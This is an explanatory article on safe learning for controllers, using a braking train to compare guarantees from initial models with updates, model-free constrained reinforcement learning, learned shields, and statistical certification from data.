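# Safe learning from an initial model with updates, compared with learning from data alone

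## Learning controllers, environment models and safety guarantees

Safe learning, a field between control engineering and machine learning, studies how a machine can improve its behaviour from experience without entering states that its designers have ruled out. The machine's controller is the rule that picks its action in each state. Engineers can write the controller by hand or let a program find it by trial and error. If they use a program, they can give it a description of the environment and a list of ways the description may be wrong, or they can have it learn from data alone. Whether they supply a description affects what anyone can later prove about the machine.

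Most work on learning by trial and error uses the reinforcement learning framework. At each step, the controller observes the state (the facts that affect what happens next) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Researchers in this field usually say "policy" where control engineers say "controller", and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

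The standard mathematical version is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and learning is a search for a policy with high value. This objective does not forbid any behaviour. A designer can discourage collisions by giving them a low reward, but a policy that collides rarely and does well otherwise may still have the highest value.

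The transition rule is a fact about the environment. An environment model is an explicit description of that rule, such as a table of probabilities or a set of differential equations, and it can be wrong. The timing of the work also matters. At design time, before the machine goes into service, engineers can write equations, collect data and spend days on a proof. At run time, the controller may have a fraction of a second to choose an action. Learning can happen in either period. Schoellig and colleagues describe the common robotics practice of training a policy in a simulator at design time and then moving it to hardware, and they also mention systems that keep adapting in deployment.

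### A train that must stop

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, introduce their method with a simple train example that illustrates most of the ideas. The train is at position x and moves at speed v. It must stop before point e, the farthest point the network's scheduler has cleared it to reach. The controller chooses at least once every T seconds whether to brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A. The safety property is x ≤ e at every moment. A learner might look for the driving pattern that saves the most time or energy while staying within that limit.

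A train that brakes at a constant rate B comes to rest after v/B seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2B. It can therefore stop in time if

x + v²/2B ≤ e.

At 20 m/s the train needs 50 m if B is 4 m/s² and 25 m if B is 8. (Real trains brake far more gently. The round numbers keep the arithmetic easy.)

Checking only that x ≤ e would not keep the train from passing e. A train 30 m short of e, moving at 20 m/s with B = 4, satisfies x ≤ e but can no longer stop in time. Schoellig and colleagues describe safety in terms of invariance, which requires a set of acceptable states that the machine can stay inside forever. The braking condition describes such a set for the train. While the brakes are on, x grows at rate v and v²/2B shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant. A train that meets the condition when it starts to brake therefore still meets it when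 it stops.

Accelerating is riskier because the controller may have to wait a full T seconds before it can change its mind. Feng and colleagues therefore permit acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e,

which adds the distance covered while accelerating to the stopping distance from the higher speed. With T = 1 s, A = 1 m/s² and B = 4 m/s², a train at 20 m/s needs about 76 m of clear track before it may accelerate. At 60 m it can still stop, but it has to start braking now.

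All of this depends on B. If the designers set B to 8 in the controller but greasy rails reduce it to 4, a train that waits until the last permitted moment starts braking 25 m before e, passes e at about 14 m/s and stops 25 m beyond it. The opposite error is harmless but slows the journey, since the train always brakes 25 m earlier than it needs to.

### Starting from a model and representing one

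It is easy to confuse two questions about a learning system: whether its designers start from a model of the environment, and whether the system ever represents one.

The labels "model-based" and "model-free" indicate whether a method uses a model of its environment, not whether the model was known in advance. Chen and colleagues treat the model as unknown beforehand in both cases. A model-based method estimates the transition rule from data and then plans as though the estimate were correct, while a model-free method learns the policy or the values of actions directly. They count a method as model-free if it needs much less memory than a full model would. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full transition table has ten million entries, while a table with the value of each action in each state has ten thousand. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-based methods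 further, into those that learn a model from data and those that use a known one.

Together, the two questions leave three positions. Purely model-free learning uses no model, either at the start or later. A train controller of this kind would make thousands of approaches to e and, without ever representing the number B, gradually favour the actions that had earned good rewards at each distance and speed.

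A designer can also build a model from data alone. The train's computer logs brake commands and changes in speed, fits a relation between them, and plans with it. Nobody wrote down the physics beforehand, but the fitted relation is an explicit model that an engineer can inspect and perhaps prove something about.

With an initial model plus updates, the designers first write down a model, for instance that speed falls at rate B under braking, and specify which changes to it they would accept, such as B being 4 or 8. The system then uses data to choose among models that people have already considered. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the general idea as a sum, in which the true dynamics equal a prior model plus an unknown part that the system learns from data. Schoellig and colleagues use nearly the same formula and note that the prior part can be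 set to zero when the dynamics are fully unknown, which leaves a model built from data alone. The sum doesn't restrict how the unknown part may behave, so the designers have to add a separate assumption about that.

Simulators blur these lines somewhat, because someone wrote equations to build the simulator but the learner never uses them as equations. Platzer (2019), in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, observes that reinforcement learning needs only a black box, such as a simulator, in which to try actions and watch the outcomes. But a train has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so trials cannot cover them all, and Platzer concludes that guarantees require a white-box model, one whose equations can be analysed. This is too strong as a general rule if it means that someone must write the equations down. Schoellig and colleagues describe a method for linear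 systems that computes a provably stabilising controller directly from sufficiently varied measurements, without first building a model. However, the engineers must know that the system is linear, and stability (settling towards a target state) is a different property from never passing e.

### What a guarantee contains

A safety guarantee is conditional on assumptions. For the train, the guarantee is roughly that x ≤ e always holds if the train starts with enough room to stop, if it brakes at rate B whenever the controller orders it to, and if the controller acts at least every T seconds. Brunke and colleagues insist that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. This also applies to learning without a model. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 paper on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical motion), Fulton and Platzer point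 out that a reinforcement learner has to assume that the response it has observed to an action is related to the response it will get in future. For example, a controller that learned to brake a train in July has to assume that the train's response then is related to its response in October, when there are leaves on the rails.

Some safety guarantees cover only the finished policy, while others also hold during learning. The difference matters because a learner has to explore, often by taking a random action some fixed fraction of the time. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real track a single random acceleration 50 m from e causes an accident, however good the final policy turns out to be. A guarantee for the finished policy is therefore enough for a system that learns in simulation and then stops learning, provided the simulator is accurate. A system that learns during operation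 needs a guarantee that holds throughout.

Safety guarantees also differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the highest, the system satisfies the constraint at every step with certainty. At the middle level, it satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability p. At the lowest, the design merely encourages safety, for example through a penalty for violations or a limit on their expected total cost, which is the usual form of constrained learning. A limit of one metre on the average overshoot, for example, permits a controller that stops perfectly on ninety-nine trips and runs 100 m past e on the hundredth. At the middle level, p may refer to a single step. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, the chance of completing a thousand steps without a violation is about 37 per cent.

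Fulton and Platzer analyse safety over all possible outcomes, ignoring how likely each one is, unless a probabilistic answer is good enough for the application. They argue that a disturbance with a probability of 5 per cent may still occur during a long drive. This argument is sound for hazards that recur on every trip. However, somebody must set a bound on what is possible, and a generous bound leads to overly cautious control of the train.

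The remaining difference is what the guarantee covers. A proof about a model's equations establishes safety only for systems that those equations describe. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train controllers, including one for a quadrotor drone with a ten-dimensional state, that met every safety constraint in their tests. They prove safety for known, deterministic dynamics, but the proof cannot establish that a particular drone in a particular wind has those dynamics. Extending the guarantee to the real machine requires the further premise that the model is accurate, meaning that it allows everything the real environment does.

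A model can be accurate in this sense without being precise. For a train that brakes at 6, a model that puts the braking rate somewhere between 4 and 8 is accurate, while one that puts it at exactly 7 is not. Designers can nearly always make a model accurate by making it vaguer, but this reduces performance, since a controller that must allow for B = 4 has to leave 50 m for braking on every approach at 20 m/s. Feng and colleagues give this overcaution as a reason to let a model become more precise at run time, as the machine gathers evidence about its surroundings.

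### Between no model and one ideal model

The comparison between the two designs goes back to Nathan Fulton and André Platzer. By 2018, several groups had shown how to keep a learner safe when its designers have one accurate model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) argued that most designers don't have such a model. They saw a "rich space of approaches" between learning that assumes one ideal model and model-free reinforcement learning, for which they said formal safety guarantees are unavailable. That claim still mostly holds. In their overview of method families seven years later, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", though they also describe safety filters that engineers can add from outside.

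Fulton and Platzer presented their method as a first example from that space. Designers start with a set of candidate models, each with a safety proof, and expand the set by modifying models in ways that also produce a proof for each new model. At run time, the controller takes only actions that are safe under every candidate that observations have not yet contradicted. The guarantee covers the learning period as well as the final policy. It depends on at least one model in the set being accurate, but the designers don't need to know which one.

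This assumption is much weaker, but the guarantee now depends on how well designers choose the set of models. Fulton and Platzer say that their updates apply whenever designers can "characterize likely ways in which an existing model will deviate from reality". For the train, a set containing B = 4 and B = 8 may cover wet and dry rails. But if ice limits braking to 2 m/s², a train at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop, and a proof based on those two models no longer applies.

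## What learning without any model can guarantee

Designers who don't know how icy the rails may get could specify no braking rate and let the train controller learn from experience. Nobody could then derive the condition x + v²/2B ≤ e, and the controller would learn about safety only from a signal that arrives when something goes wrong. Most model-free methods provide this signal as a number called the cost, separate from the reward.

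### Safety as a limit on expected cost

The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function C(s, a, s′) and a limit d to the ordinary process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write J(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected discounted cost, the expectation of C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …. The task is to

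maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For the train, C could be 1 at the step when it passes e and 0 at every other step. Designers can add further costs, each with its own limit. Since the learner does not know the transition rule, it cannot calculate J_C(π) and must estimate it from its past trips.

A common way to solve the problem is the Lagrange multiplier method, which puts a price ν on cost and maximises

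J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d).

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy with the multiplier ν held fixed and updating ν to max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit d and falls while it stays below, so the correction comes only after the policy has exceeded the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, a 2019 paper, identifies as a major drawback that the method ensures a safe policy at convergence but guarantees nothing about the policies it tries during training.

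Achiam and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated four-legged robot. It earned reward for running in a wide circle, and leaving a narrower safe zone counted as a violation. Under the multiplier method, violations stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th training iteration, when the robot learned to run. They then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. A fixed penalty chosen by hand worked no better. With a penalty of 1, the robot committed a huge number of violations, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

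According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier convergence guarantees for this family of methods covered only the average policy, so a learner could break the limit in half of its episodes and make up for it in the others. With the paper's algorithm, the fraction of episodes that exceed the limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero as training goes on, but the algorithm still can't guarantee that a particular episode will be safe.

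Constrained Policy Optimization was an attempt to control the cost at every update. The algorithm predicts the cost of a new policy from data gathered under the old one, a prediction that is reliable only if the two policies act alike. It therefore searches a small "trust region" around the old policy, in which the average difference between the two, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence, is at most δ. Among the policies there with a predicted cost of at most d, it takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Achiam and colleagues prove that

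J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from switching to the new policy for one step.

This guarantees only that the limit is nearly satisfied, and the allowed excess can be large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.07. The working algorithm also replaces the exact quantities with approximations and sample estimates, and it has a recovery step for updates that still break the limit. In the experiments, costs stayed much closer to the limit than the bound guarantees, following it almost exactly in two simple tasks and remaining close to it in the others. The theorem helps justify the algorithm's design, but it would be of little use for certifying the safety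 of a system such as a railway.

### Accidents within the limit

A limit on an average permits individual accidents, such as the train overshooting badly on one trip in a hundred. Discounting weakens the limit further. If passing e costs 1 and γ is 0.99, an accident at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so a train that is certain to pass e at that step still meets a limit of d = 0.01.

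Designers can partly fix this by assigning a cost of 1 to each accident and not discounting costs. The expected cost is then at least the probability of an accident, so limiting the expected cost to d also limits that probability to d. But the usual methods do not define cumulative cost this way, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that limiting cumulative cost does not guarantee a stated probability of staying safe.

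Some costs can sensibly be limited on average. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example with a limit of 0.5, in which the best policy takes a risky action half the time, although a run that takes it can end above the limit. This is reasonable for brake wear or energy use, because a low value on one trip offsets a high value on another, but a trip without a collision does not offset a trip with one.

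When costs cannot be negative, a policy meets the expected-cost limit d = 0 exactly when, with probability one, no run incurs any cost. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, use this equivalence to state hard safety without a model. The learner still has to find a policy that meets the constraint, and it may have to break the constraint to do so.

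### The first move

Suppose a learner has k actions, one safe and the others fatal, and has no information that tells them apart. Any rule for choosing its first move assigns each action a probability. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one action has a probability of 1/k or less. In the environment where that action is the safe one, the learner fails on its first move with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

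With two actions this is 50 per cent, and with ten it is 90 per cent. If the learner must make m such choices in a row, each among k new unlabelled actions, then in some environment its chance of survival is at most (1/k)^m. For ten choices between two actions, that is about one in a thousand. A better algorithm or a faster computer makes no difference, because the k environments look identical until the learner acts, and a fatal action ends the learning.

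People use prior knowledge to tell a brake lever from an accelerator. A model-free learner that receives its actions as "number 1" and "number 2" does not have that knowledge unless someone builds it in, so even real choices can be this symmetrical for the learner.

Researchers in several branches of the field accept that learning without prior knowledge cannot guarantee safety. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) observes that a learner exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, state that a learner starting with no information cannot ensure zero violations, even with high probability. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, say the same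 of their setting, in which the controller builds a model from scratch. The obstacle is the lack of prior knowledge, so it affects every data-only approach, including those that go on to learn a model.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a long-run counterpart. The result covers agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance and must eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, then every event either happens or the agent at some point loses the ability to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent is either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer cause its own destruction. The theorem concerns very general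 agents over unlimited time, so it has little bearing on a train controller with a known list of states. It shows, however, that eventual optimality in any environment is a poor goal for a machine that can break.

### Knowledge that can replace a model

The first-move argument does not apply if the learner's failures are not final, or if it has some information that distinguishes the actions. This information most commonly comes from a safe baseline policy, a way of behaving that people already know to be acceptable, such as the driving rules a railway has followed for years. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes such a policy because the learner knows nothing else about its environment at the beginning.

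Huang and colleagues show how a learner can explore gradually beyond a baseline policy. They scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1, set a limit τ, and assume that the baseline's expected cost is at most τ − κ, where κ is a positive margin. The learner starts by following the baseline, except that at t steps of the episode it acts at random with a small probability ε₀. This adds at most ε₀t to the expected cost, which therefore stays within τ if ε₀t is at most κ.

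The learner uses the resulting data to estimate the transition rule and computes a bound U on the error in the costs it predicts from that estimate. While U is large, the learner stays close to the baseline. Once U is small enough, the learner admits every policy whose predicted cost plus U is at most τ − ε₀t, and explores with the one it is most uncertain about. Huang and colleagues prove that with high probability every exploration episode stays within the limit. They also find that the learner needs about as much data as it would without the constraint, up to constant factors.

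The method estimates a model, so it is not purely model-free. Its limit also applies to expected cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and τ is 0.05, one exploration episode in twenty may end in a crash without breaking the guarantee. A designer cannot set τ = 0, because κ must lie strictly between 0 and τ. Even with a baseline that never crashes, this learner can explore only if somebody accepts a small risk of crashing.

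Cohen and colleagues use a mentor in a similar role. Their agent leaves exploration to the mentor, deferring more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. But this guarantees good performance only if the mentor performs well, and a human driver's habits from dry rails may not work on icy ones.

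Another option is to assume that similar actions have similar effects. Suppose that changing the brake command by one unit moves the stopping point by at most L metres, and that a known safe command leaves m metres to spare. Any command within m/L units of it is then also safe, and trying one can reveal more safe commands. Kandel and Moura make a similar assumption, that the constraints vary smoothly. They also assume that one safe input is known for the first time step and that more than a single narrow path leads to the goal (the "tightrope assumption"). Their controller keeps an extra margin from every constraint. It calculates this margin from its own prediction errors, so the margin shrinks as the errors do.

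They tested the controller in simulations of battery charging and of a car avoiding obstacles, with a probabilistic guarantee. They also exclude hybrid dynamics, in which a system switches abruptly between modes. For example, a train switches modes when its wheels lock and begin to slide, and at that point a slightly stronger brake command can have a very different effect.

Designers can also arrange for failures not to matter. Cohen and colleagues point out that much of reinforcement learning assumes an ergodic environment, where the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner that someone can lift off a rug. For a train, it holds only in a simulator, and guarantees from the simulator apply to the real track only as far as the simulator is accurate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an example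 of how little prior knowledge may be enough to learn safely. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

### How many failures it takes to learn

If a learner can survive failures, we can ask how many it needs to identify what is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues answer this first for K machines, M of which are unsafe. Trying unsafe machine a causes damage with probability μₐ. The learner tries machines at random and permanently drops each one the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a safe machine and causes at most M damaging events. The expected number of tries on unsafe machines is at most the sum of 1/μₐ over those machines. If nine of ten machines each cause damage a tenth of the time, that limit is 90 tries, and the paper's bound on total rounds implies that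 the learner finds all nine within about 113 rounds on average.

Tolerating some damage makes the problem harder. If the designers accept machines that fail up to 10 per cent of the time, one failure no longer shows that a machine is unsafe, so the learner needs a statistical test. If they want to keep machines that fail at most 5 per cent of the time, and accept wrongly discarding one in twenty of those, the bound on the expected number of tries rises to about 146 for each unsafe machine.

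A controller's action may also cause damage long afterwards, as when a train can no longer stop in time but has not yet passed e. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) notes that a model-free learner does not know in advance which states it can stay safe from.

Castellano and colleagues let the learner find the boundary by working backwards. It marks a state-action pair as unsafe if the pair causes damage, or if it leads to a state in which every available action already has a mark. After enough passes the marks reach back from e to the last point at which braking still helps. In a finite environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of samples until the learner has found every unsafe pair is at most

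(L + 1)·(|S||A|/ρ)·log(|S||A| + 1),

where L is now the longest delay before damage can show and ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The finished policy can then avoid damage with probability one, which is a hard guarantee obtained without a model.

For 1,000 states, 10 actions, a delay of 20 steps and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives about 190 million samples. Castellano and colleagues concede that the bound is loose. The proof also assumes that the learner can sample any state-action pair at any time. On a real railway, this would mean placing the train at any position and speed and observing the result, so in practice it requires a simulator. Castellano and colleagues also accept that unsafe events are unavoidable during model-free training, and aim only to limit their number.

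### Learned shields and filters

Engineers often protect a learner with a shield, which blocks or replaces actions not shown to be safe and lets the learner choose freely among the rest. A shield normally uses a model to judge which actions are safe. Two recent methods replace the model with an estimate learned from experience.

ProSh, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, gives the learner a budget for the expected cost it may still incur. A "critic", a neural network trained on past costs, estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The learner proposes probabilities for its actions and allots part of the budget to each. If the allotments exceed the budget on average, ProSh's shield shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost to bring the average down to the budget. If even that estimate exceeds the budget, the shield uses that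 action alone.

The guarantee holds during training. If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ_c is the discount factor for cost, the expected cost is at most the starting budget plus

2γ_cΔ/(1 − γ_c).

At γ_c = 0.99 the extra term is 198Δ, so keeping the overshoot below 1 requires the critic's error never to exceed about 0.005. Nobody can check this during training, because measuring Δ requires the true costs that the critic estimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as exact table-based learning with sufficient exploration. But sufficient exploration includes trying the dangerous actions, so the bound is weakest early in training, when protection is most needed.

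ProSh's measured results are better than this suggests. It was tested on six simulated tasks, with three runs of each method per task. ProSh stayed under a cost limit of 10 throughout training on two running tasks, and after the first few steps on two circling tasks. The other two tasks involved steering around hazards and had a limit of 5. With the car-like robot, ProSh exceeded the limit only when the spread between runs was included. With the simpler robot, its average cost stayed below the limit, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still class ProSh as unsafe on that task. Constrained Policy Optimization broke the limit on all six tasks. None of these results shows that a robot never entered a forbidden state, because "safe" here means staying under a positive cost limit.

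In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) aim for hard safety instead. They divide states into safe, unsafe and irrecoverable. A car doing 80 km/h one metre from the kerb, for example, is in an irrecoverable state. Their reward is positive in acceptable states and includes a penalty for entering an unsafe one, which they scale up over time to offset discounting. The value of a state, which is the best total reward a controller can achieve from it, is then positive for safe states and negative for irrecoverable ones. The filter allows an action if its learned value is above a threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest learned value.

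With the exact value function and a threshold of zero, a system that starts in a safe state provably stays in one. A trained network only approximates that function, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold until violations stop. In a simulated car task, over ten runs evaluated on 100 episodes each, a threshold of 67.38 gave no violations and an average return of 7.08. The unfiltered policy averaged 46.38 but was safe in under 2 per cent of episodes. When the same filter was applied to a policy trained separately with PPO, a standard algorithm, the share of safe episodes fell to 98.8 per cent.

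They also tried the filter on a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. They trained it in a simulator fitted to data from the limb, whose typical error was about 15 degrees, half the limit. The limb stayed within the limit on the path they tested, but only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one limb and one path. Deriving a probability of failure from such trials requires a statistical certificate, which is a different kind of argument.

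### Whether guarantees are "unavailable"

Fulton and Platzer's 2019 statement that formal safety guarantees are unavailable for model-free reinforcement learning was too strong if read literally. Achiam and colleagues had already published a theorem that limits expected cost at every update, and the later theorems on finite environments and on ProSh also contradict the statement. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe a decisive shift towards model-free methods since 2017, but they list as an open problem whether one important kind of safety proof stays valid when a neural network only approximates the function the proof relies on.

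But Fulton and Platzer meant a stricter guarantee, a proof that the safety property never fails during or after learning. In that sense the statement still holds for a learner with no prior knowledge, and the first-move argument means that no future algorithm will overturn it. The closest results all fall short of this guarantee. Castellano and colleagues obtain hard safety for the finished policy but allow failures during training. ProSh's guarantee covers training, but only for expected cost and with an error term that nobody can measure. The filter of Sue and colleagues would give hard safety at every step if it had the exact value function, but that function already specifies which states are recoverable.

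Designers can get stronger guarantees by adding a baseline policy or a smoothness assumption. Such knowledge is often easier to obtain than a set of equations, but less informative. A railway that knows its drivers' present practice is safe can let a learner explore close to that practice with little expected loss. It cannot work out from the practice alone whether a train would still stop in time on ice. With the formula v²/2B, it can calculate the stopping distance from speed v at any new braking rate B.

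## Certifying a controller from data without an initial model

A railway that has no formula for stopping distance can still run a finished controller many times and count how often the train passes e. If the controller fails with probability p on each trip and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n trips go well, any p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05 is implausible. The largest plausible p is about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial has had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

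This guarantee is valid without any knowledge of the brakes, but it takes many trips to obtain when failures are rare. The railway needs about three million trips without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one trip in a million ends beyond e. With 100 trains that each make 100 stops a day, this takes 300 days. A single overshoot in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips.

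The rule also bounds the failure rate in some tests of learned filters. Sue and colleagues saw no violations with their simulated car in ten runs of 100 episodes each. If each run produced its own filter, 100 episodes without a violation show only that the filter fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. The bound does not apply if the researchers chose the filter's threshold by looking at the same episodes.

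*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, their developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to cover the same total distance. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

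A car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles is 1.5 and the chance of none is about 22 per cent. Kalra and Paddock also consider tests that allow for deaths. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If they are 5 per cent safer, it takes 215 billion miles. More common events need much less driving to test for. There are 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the equivalent test requires 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months of driving. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", and they list mathematical modelling among the methods that should supplement road tests.

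These figures apply only to a fixed controller under the test conditions. If the train's controller is still learning, the first million trips tested a different controller from the one now in service. Trips on dry summer rails also come from a different distribution than trips in October.

### Designing and certifying with the same data

Testing also uses up data. An engineer with 1,000 recorded trips might design the controller from 500 of them and test it on the rest. Using more trips for design gives a better controller but a looser bound, because fewer are left for the test. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids the split. It works with any algorithm that designs a controller from data, including one that trains a neural network. It needs N independent recorded trials from one distribution and a property that a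 controller either meets or fails on each trial.

Pick-to-Learn starts with an initial controller and an empty training list T. It checks the controller on every trial outside T. If the controller fails on any of them, Pick-to-Learn adds the trial with the worst failure to T, and the design algorithm produces a new controller from the trials in T alone. It stops when the controller succeeds on every trial outside T.

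Suppose 10 trials out of 1,000 were enough. The other 990 did not go into the design, and the controller handles all of them, so they serve as something close to a test set. They are not quite a test set, because the loop used them to choose which trials to add and when to stop. The theorem corrects for this. If T ends with k trials, then with confidence at least 1 − δ the probability of failure on a new trial is at most ε, where ε is the solution between k/N and 1 of

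(δ/N) · Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] · (1 − ε)^−(N − m) = 1.

The sum runs over m from k to N − 1, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For N = 1,000 and 99 per cent confidence, a list of 10 trials gives a bound of about 2.5 per cent, and a list of 100 gives about 14 per cent. A design is therefore easier to certify when fewer trials determine it.

The bound doesn't depend on how the design algorithm works or on the distribution of the trials, which can be unknown. But even if the initial controller succeeds on every trial (k = 0), the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 4.5/N, somewhat worse than the 3/N of a plain test. Getting the bound down to one in a million would therefore still take millions of trials.

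In one case study, a simulated drone has 64 time steps to reach a target through gusts of wind without entering forbidden regions. Pick-to-Learn used 50 trials, each a record of the gusts during one flight, and certified a success probability above 64 per cent with 99.2 per cent confidence, on average over 100 repetitions. The formula implies that about seven records were enough to determine a controller with that bound.

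Paccagnan and colleagues compare this with an established method that uses the data to build a set of models wide enough to contain the true one with high confidence, then designs a controller for the worst model in the set. With the same number of records, the established method certified only 38 per cent. Pick-to-Learn used a version of that method as its design algorithm, but with a much narrower set of models, because the guarantee no longer depended on the set containing the true model. Pick-to-Learn's controllers also succeeded more often in simulation, especially when there were few records.

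The drone example still needs a model, because the loop uses the drone's equations of motion or a simulator to work out how each new controller would have fared in gusts recorded earlier. The wind's distribution is the only unknown. Another case study uses only the end states of an oscillator, which an engineer could in principle measure without knowing any equations. From 2,000 end states, Pick-to-Learn constructed a region and certified, with 99 per cent confidence, that a new end state falls outside it at most 3.4 per cent of the time (a figure averaged over 20,000 repetitions). But this certificate describes where an existing system ends up, so it does not help anyone choose an action.

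### Linear systems

The methods so far need many trials because they assume nothing about how the machine's response in one state relates to its response in another. Suppose an engineer knows that the machine is linear, which means that its next state is

x⁺ = Ax + Bu,

where x lists the state variables, u lists the control inputs, and A and B are fixed but unknown matrices. The engineer can then scale recorded transitions and add them together, and the result is another transition that the machine can make.

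For example, suppose a machine with one state variable goes from 1 to 1.2 with no input, and from 1.2 to 2.44 with an input of 1. Multiplying the first record by 2.44 and the second by −1.2, then adding them, gives a starting state of 1, an input of −1.2 and a next state of 0. An input of −1.2 in state 1 therefore leads to 0, and the controller u = −1.2x takes the machine from any state to 0 in one step. Finding this controller didn't require trying that input in state 1 or working out that A is 1.2 and B is 1.

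The general result is Willems' fundamental lemma, which Schoellig and colleagues state for controllable linear systems, those whose inputs can steer them to any state. An engineer records one run and cuts it into overlapping windows of L steps. If the inputs varied enough, a sequence of L inputs and outputs is possible for the system exactly when it is a weighted sum of the recorded windows. To check the inputs, the engineer cuts them into windows of L + n steps, where n is the number of state variables, and writes each window as a column of a matrix. The inputs varied enough if no row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the others.

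De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, use the lemma to compute controllers. They put the recorded states in a matrix X₀, the inputs in U₀ and the next states in X₁, so that X₁ = AX₀ + BU₀. For a controller u = Kx, they choose a matrix G such that X₀G is the identity matrix and U₀G = K. Then

X₁G = AX₀G + BU₀G = A + BK.

The matrix A + BK determines how the machine behaves under the controller, and it can be computed from data alone as X₁G. A computer can therefore search for a G that makes the machine stable. De Persis and Tesi tried this on a simulated chemical reactor that is unstable without control and has four state variables and two inputs. The condition on the inputs requires at least 14 samples. They used 15, taken a tenth of a second apart, and found a controller that stabilises the reactor.

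This method skips fitting A and B, but it still assumes, as a fit would, that some A and B describe the machine in every state. De Persis and Tesi show that the same data also determine A and B, by an ordinary least-squares fit. Saying that the method works without a model is therefore a little misleading.

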